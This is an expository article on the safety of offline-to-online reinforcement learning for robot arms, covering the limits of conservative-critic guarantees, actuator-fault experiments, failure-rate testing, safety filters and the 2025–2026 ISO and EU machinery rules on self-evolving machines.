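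A guarantee about average return can also allow rare breakages. An attempt at the peg task can lose at most 1 in return, so breaking something once in 1,000 attempts lowers a policy's expected return by at most 0.001. Even a safe-improvement theorem with a margin of 0.01, far tighter than anything Theorem 3.6 gives on realistic data, would allow ten breakages in 1,000 attempts.

A lab could account for breakages by giving them a reward of −1,000. But the sampling-error term in Theorem 3.6 grows almost in proportion to the largest possible reward magnitude, so the guarantee would become about a thousand times looser.

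### When the robot or its surroundings change

CQL's penalty does not account for changes in an action's effect. Suppose a new frame has tighter holes, which lowers the value of pressing slowly from 0.60 to 0.20. The critic still estimates it at 0.58, so it overestimates one of the most common actions in the data by 0.38.

The same point applies to critics trained in simulation, according to As and colleagues, because changed dynamics alter future returns even for familiar states and actions. All their policies solved the tasks in simulation. On the real arm, the policy found the cube and approached it but often failed to grasp it, and the real car often overshot its parking spot.

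Policies with similarly good scores under the original conditions could differ in how well they handled new ones. In a study by As and colleagues on the four-legged Go1 robot, a policy trained in 128 varied simulated environments scored about the same in simulation as one trained in 8,192, but it was less stable on the real robot.

A person who reaches into the workspace changes both the camera images and which collisions are possible. If the recordings show only an empty bench, they contain no information about either change.

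Some theorems cover a stated set of changes, for example any payload up to two kilograms. They apply to the policy that does best in the worst case within that set. Somebody has to choose the set, and the theorem guarantees nothing outside it. Finding the policy also takes too much computation for large problems, as Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) note in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*.

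### Tests with faulty motors

The 2024 study simulated actuator faults by changing the torque commands of walking robots. It tested TD3+BC, IQL and BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions like those in the data. All three were more vulnerable to these faults than policies trained online, and adding disturbed recordings to the training data did not significantly improve the results.

The 2025 study by the same group tested whether fine-tuning could fix this. Each fault multiplies each joint's command by a separate factor, which stays fixed for the whole episode. The factors lie between 0.7 and 1.3 for the hopping and running robots and between 0.5 and 1.5 for Ant. The researchers either drew them at random or searched for the worst ones. The search mixes a group of candidate faults and keeps those that reduce the robot's reward most.

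The policies were pre-trained with TD3+BC on expert recordings for five million steps, then fine-tuned for one million steps with ordinary TD3, which has no imitation term. The scores below are for no fault, random faults and worst-case faults, in that order. An expert scores 100.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111 / 63 / 14 | 97 / 75 / 12 | 120 / 87 / −21 |
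| Online from scratch, worst-case faults | 81 / 77 / 57 | 34 / 31 / 28 | 34 / 32 / 24 |
| Fine-tuned without faults | 89 / 79 / 17 | 93 / 73 / 41 | 128 / 103 / 33 |
| Fine-tuned with random faults | 103 / 96 / 57 | 94 / 83 / 52 | 134 / 105 / 56 |
| Fine-tuned with worst-case faults | 84 / 89 / 84 | 90 / 74 / 55 | 130 / 100 / 92 |

The offline policies performed close to the expert or better when the robot had no faults, but were nearly useless under worst-case faults. Under those faults, the Ant policy did worse than random actions would on an undamaged robot. Fine-tuning with worst-case faults recovered most of the lost performance on Hopper and Ant, but only about half on HalfCheetah. It also lowered the fault-free score on Hopper from 111 to 84.

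Ayabe and colleagues conclude that conservative offline learning and robustness to such faults are incompatible. For example, if one joint's motor delivers only 70% of the commanded torque, the policy has to command 1.43 times as much to compensate. The policy can't learn to do this if the recordings never contain such a command and the method keeps the policy close to the recordings.

The table supports the weaker conclusion that removing conservatism was not enough and that practice with faults made the larger difference. Fine-tuning without faults also removed the imitation term, yet the hopping robot still scored only 17 under the worst faults. Neither study tested CQL or Cal-QL, although CQL's penalty would also lower the values of commands missing from the data.

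A variant raised the share of disturbed episodes when the policy was improving and lowered it when the policy got worse. After one million steps, its worst-case scores were 88, 63 and 98, slightly better than with a fixed share. But over three million steps, its score on the undisturbed hopping task fell from 100 to 75 and then rose to 98, so it didn't reliably preserve normal performance.

These faults are also mild in that they scale the command, so a joint with a command of zero is unaffected, whereas a dragging cable or a shove from a person acts on the arm whatever the policy commands. According to the paper, delays and motors at their torque limit would need a different method. A real robot would also have to practise with deliberately bad torques, and performance typically dropped at the start of fine-tuning even in simulation.

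### Thousands of policies in seven minutes

Theorem 3.6 is about one policy, the best under CQL's penalised objective for a fixed dataset. The peg robot learned for seven minutes at ten commands a second. If it updated its policy once per command, as in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, it went through about 4,200 policies.

There are two main obstacles to extending the guarantee to every policy produced during fine-tuning. Each policy determines which data the next one learns from, and none of them is the optimum that the theorem describes. Zhou and colleagues' method has also dropped the penalty and the recordings by this stage. The number of policies is a smaller problem. If the data were fixed, a standard correction for 4,200 simultaneous guarantees at 95% confidence would roughly double the sampling error.

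Cal-QL's regret theorem bounds only the total regret over all the policies used during online fine-tuning, so it gives no guarantee for the policy currently controlling the arm.

### What a run of successes can establish

Trials can provide evidence about a particular policy without the theorems' assumptions about critics. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%.

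If a policy fails with probability p, it succeeds in all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, so a policy that fails one time in eight could plausibly pass such a test. Six of ConRFT's eight tasks ended with 20 successes in 20 trials.

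| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Movement at ten seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Above 13.9% | 20 | 3 minutes |
| Above 5% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| Above 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |

A single failure raises the last requirement from 2,995 trials to about 4,740. The times also don't include putting the parts back after each attempt.

The count applies only to the kinds of failure that somebody recorded. Twenty successful insertions are no evidence about force if nobody measured it. The trials also have to resemble later use, so twenty insertions with one frame under the same lamp are weak evidence about a different frame in daylight.

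The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which is reasonable for a finished system in unchanging conditions. Zhao and colleagues treat thoroughly retraining a component as changing that rate, so the count has to restart. Even a small update can matter, as it did for the gripper that went from always succeeding to always failing after moving 0.3 millimetres.

Pooling attempts across updates doesn't solve this. If 3,000 successive policies each make one successful attempt, this is evidence only about their average failure rate, and the last policy could still fail 5% of the time. A robot that never stops learning doesn't make enough attempts with any one policy, so a lab has to freeze a policy to measure its failure rate. Every later update then requires another 8.3 hours of movement if the target is one failure in 1,000.

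Zhao and colleagues show how prior evidence can shorten the test. Suppose an assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that the failure rate is at most a very low value ε. Under the most cautious assumptions that fit this belief, the confidence that the rate is below p after n failure-free trials is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

This is their formula for the case without failures. With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.00001 and p = 0.001, it gives 95% confidence after 755 trials instead of 2,995. With θ = 0.5, it takes about 2,970 trials, so a weak prior belief barely reduces the number of trials.

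A prior confidence of 90% is hard to justify for a neural network that has just changed, but easier to justify for a simple safety subsystem that engineers can check by ordinary means, such as one that stops a vehicle. Updating the policy doesn't change that subsystem, so the existing evidence about it still applies. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that a new policy may make different mistakes, which the subsystem may be worse at catching.

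### Limits on speed and force

The simplest protections limit the arm's movements whatever the policy commands. A speed limit caps the energy of a collision. A system that measures the distance to people can slow the arm as someone approaches.

Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 11 centimetres before it stops, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 56 centimetres in the same time. The arm therefore has to start reacting while the person is at least 67 centimetres away, plus a margin for sensor errors. If a heavier payload halves the deceleration, this minimum distance grows to 1.14 metres, before the sensor margin.

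Changed conditions can therefore make these protections fail too. But a lab can measure a braking distance in a few minutes, without having to repeat the measurement after every policy update.

Force limits allow contact but limit how hard the arm presses. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, arms with power and force limiting usually work without safety fences. How much a given force hurts depends on how much of the tool's surface makes contact. Ten newtons spread over a square centimetre is a pressure of 100 kilopascals, but on the one-square-millimetre tip of a peg the pressure is a hundred times as high. A limit that protects a hand may not protect the workpiece, since a force that barely hurts a finger can bend the pins of a circuit board.

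Labs have already combined such protections with fine-tuning, as in the arm experiments with boxes and compliant control. These protections don't prevent every problem, as the two faults with IBRL showed.

### Barrier functions, reachability and backup controllers

A control barrier function h(s) is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows an action only if it doesn't use up the remaining margin too quickly:

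$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

When the policy's command breaks this rule, the filter executes the nearest command that satisfies it. Let h be the distance between the gripper and a board, and η be 0.2. If the gripper starts 50 millimetres away and the policy keeps commanding movements of 30 millimetres towards the board, the filter allows 10 millimetres, then 8, then 6.4. After ten commands, or one second, the gripper is still about 5 millimetres from the board.

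The proof requires a model of how commands move the arm, accurate measurements, and at least one permitted command in every state. Some errors do little damage. If the arm always moves 30% farther than commanded, it covers 26% of the remaining distance to the board each time instead of 20%, and still never reaches it. But if the board is two millimetres closer than its position in the model, the gripper heads for a point two millimetres inside the board. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the gripper would end up pressing on the board with a force of about two newtons.

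Peg insertion requires contact, so h can't be the distance to the frame. It could be the force limit minus the contact force, but the filter would then need a model of contact, which is much harder to get right than a model of movement through air.

Reachability filters use the feasible states described earlier, those from which the robot can still avoid a violation. An exact calculation finds every state from which some controller can avoid a violation despite any disturbance up to a stated size. The policy may act freely inside this set, and a safe controller takes over at the edge. The calculation is impractical for an arm with seven joints, because dividing each of its seven positions and seven speeds into only ten parts gives a grid of 10¹⁴ cells. FOCAL's hazard critic learns from recordings instead, which avoids the calculation but loses the guarantee.

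A backup controller needs less computation. Before each command, the system checks that a simple manoeuvre such as braking would still work from the next state. If not, the system starts the manoeuvre immediately. This assumes that the prediction is right and that the manoeuvre ends in a safe state. Stopping is usually safe for an arm, but a walking robot that stops may fall over, and an arm that stops while pinning someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped.

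The arm experiments described earlier relied mostly on simpler protections, so they don't show how well barrier filters, reachability filters or automatic backup controllers work with offline-to-online fine-tuning. In 2026, As and colleagues still needed people for safety and to reset the robots.

### How a filter changes what the robot learns

A filter also affects the training data. If the policy commands the fast slide and the filter replaces it with a slow press that succeeds, the lab has to decide which action to store.

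If the lab stores the fast slide, the critic learns that this command leads to success, which is true only while the filter is on. Ayabe and colleagues deliberately store the policy's command with the result of the disturbed one so that the policy learns to compensate for a faulty motor. If the lab does the same with a safety filter, the policy learns to rely on the filter.

If the lab stores the slow press instead, the record is accurate, but the critic gets no data on the result of a fast slide. Its estimate of 0.80 stays uncorrected, as it would offline, and the policy keeps requesting the fast slide. Acting usually corrects overestimates because the robot tries the overvalued action, which the filter prevents here. Subtracting a small amount from the reward each time the filter intervenes could help, but the critic then has to learn where the interventions happen.

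### What the 2025 robot standard asks

ISO revised both parts of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself (ISO, 2025), and part 2 covers its installation for a particular job (ISO, 2025). Machine learning doesn't appear in the foreword or introduction of either part.

The standard covers safeguards outside the policy. Part 1 has sections on monitoring speed and on limiting motion, stopping time and stopping distance. It also introduces two classes of robot and includes a maximum-force test for the first class. Part 2 covers speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and how to validate contact limits.

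The revision avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be validated as collaborative. Part 2 includes the workpieces and the task program in its definition of the application. A learned policy plausibly counts as part of the task program, so updating it could change the application the lab validated, even if the arm stays the same. The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't apply to an arm that learns in someone's home.

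### What the EU Machinery Regulation asks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) deals with learning more directly. It replaces the old Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as van der Zwaan notes in *From freeze to flow*. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", its main requirements include these:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
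- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable when it goes on sale.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

For all machines, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase.

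Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights many times a minute, so no manufacturer could check every version. The practical way to comply is probably to make the machine safe for any command the policy might send, using limits that learning can't alter. Luo and colleagues apply the same principle when they require the low-level controller to be safe enough for random actions. A pessimistic critic can't replace these limits, because training changes how pessimistic it is.

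The rules are stricter when learning is part of the safety function. According to the European Parliament's summary, self-evolving safety components based on machine learning need third-party assessment, as do machines with such systems built in. A learned safety critic that blocks dangerous commands would probably need one, but a learned policy behind a fixed speed limiter might not, because the limiter performs the safety function.

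Freezing the policy before sale may not take it out of the "self-evolving" category. The certification company Intertek says in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that the term may cover pre-trained models that adapt during operation. An update after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a risk that calls for certain new protective measures. Planned fine-tuning is therefore not a substantial modification, but it falls under the original risk assessment. The regulation exempts machinery specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, though an ordinary commercial arm in a laboratory may not qualify.

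Part of the law is still unsettled. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now move into the Machinery Regulation. The stated reason was to avoid overlaps between the two laws, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

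The European Commission has until August 2028 to add those requirements. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that this leaves a gap in workers' protection until then. They say the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. It does have the rules described above on self-evolving machines, but the AI Act's requirements on data governance and quality management go further. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards during the transition, though Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't require.

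### Pessimism as one layer among several

The strongest argument for pessimism applies to robots that also have these other protections. A filter prevents the robot from trying dangerous actions, so practice can't correct the critic's estimates of their value. A pessimistic critic keeps those estimates low without any trials, provided such actions are rare in the recordings. The policy then chooses dangerous actions less often, so the filter has fewer to block.

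As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy outputs a dangerous command in one attempt out of 100, and the safety filter fails to block one such command in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 attempts. If pessimism makes the policy output dangerous commands a tenth as often, the rate falls to once in a million. A modest effect on the policy could therefore matter even though no theorem guarantees it.

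It is doubtful that the policy and the filter fail independently, because a camera knocked out of place can cause errors in both at the same time. A force limit based on the arm's own torque sensors is a better safeguard for a camera-guided policy than a filter that uses the same images.

Pessimism also helps only while the critic stays pessimistic, and both ConRFT and Zhou et al. dropped the penalty when practice began. Familiar actions must also stay safe, but a heavier payload can make a recorded movement dangerous. An imitation term might keep the policy away from unfamiliar actions just as well as the penalty does. In PA-RL's simulations, the calibrated penalty wasn't enough on its own.

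A lab could test directly whether the penalty reduces how often the filter intervenes. It would pre-train one policy with the penalty and one without, let each practise behind the same filter, and compare the number of interventions per 1,000 commands. This would take far fewer attempts than waiting for something to break.
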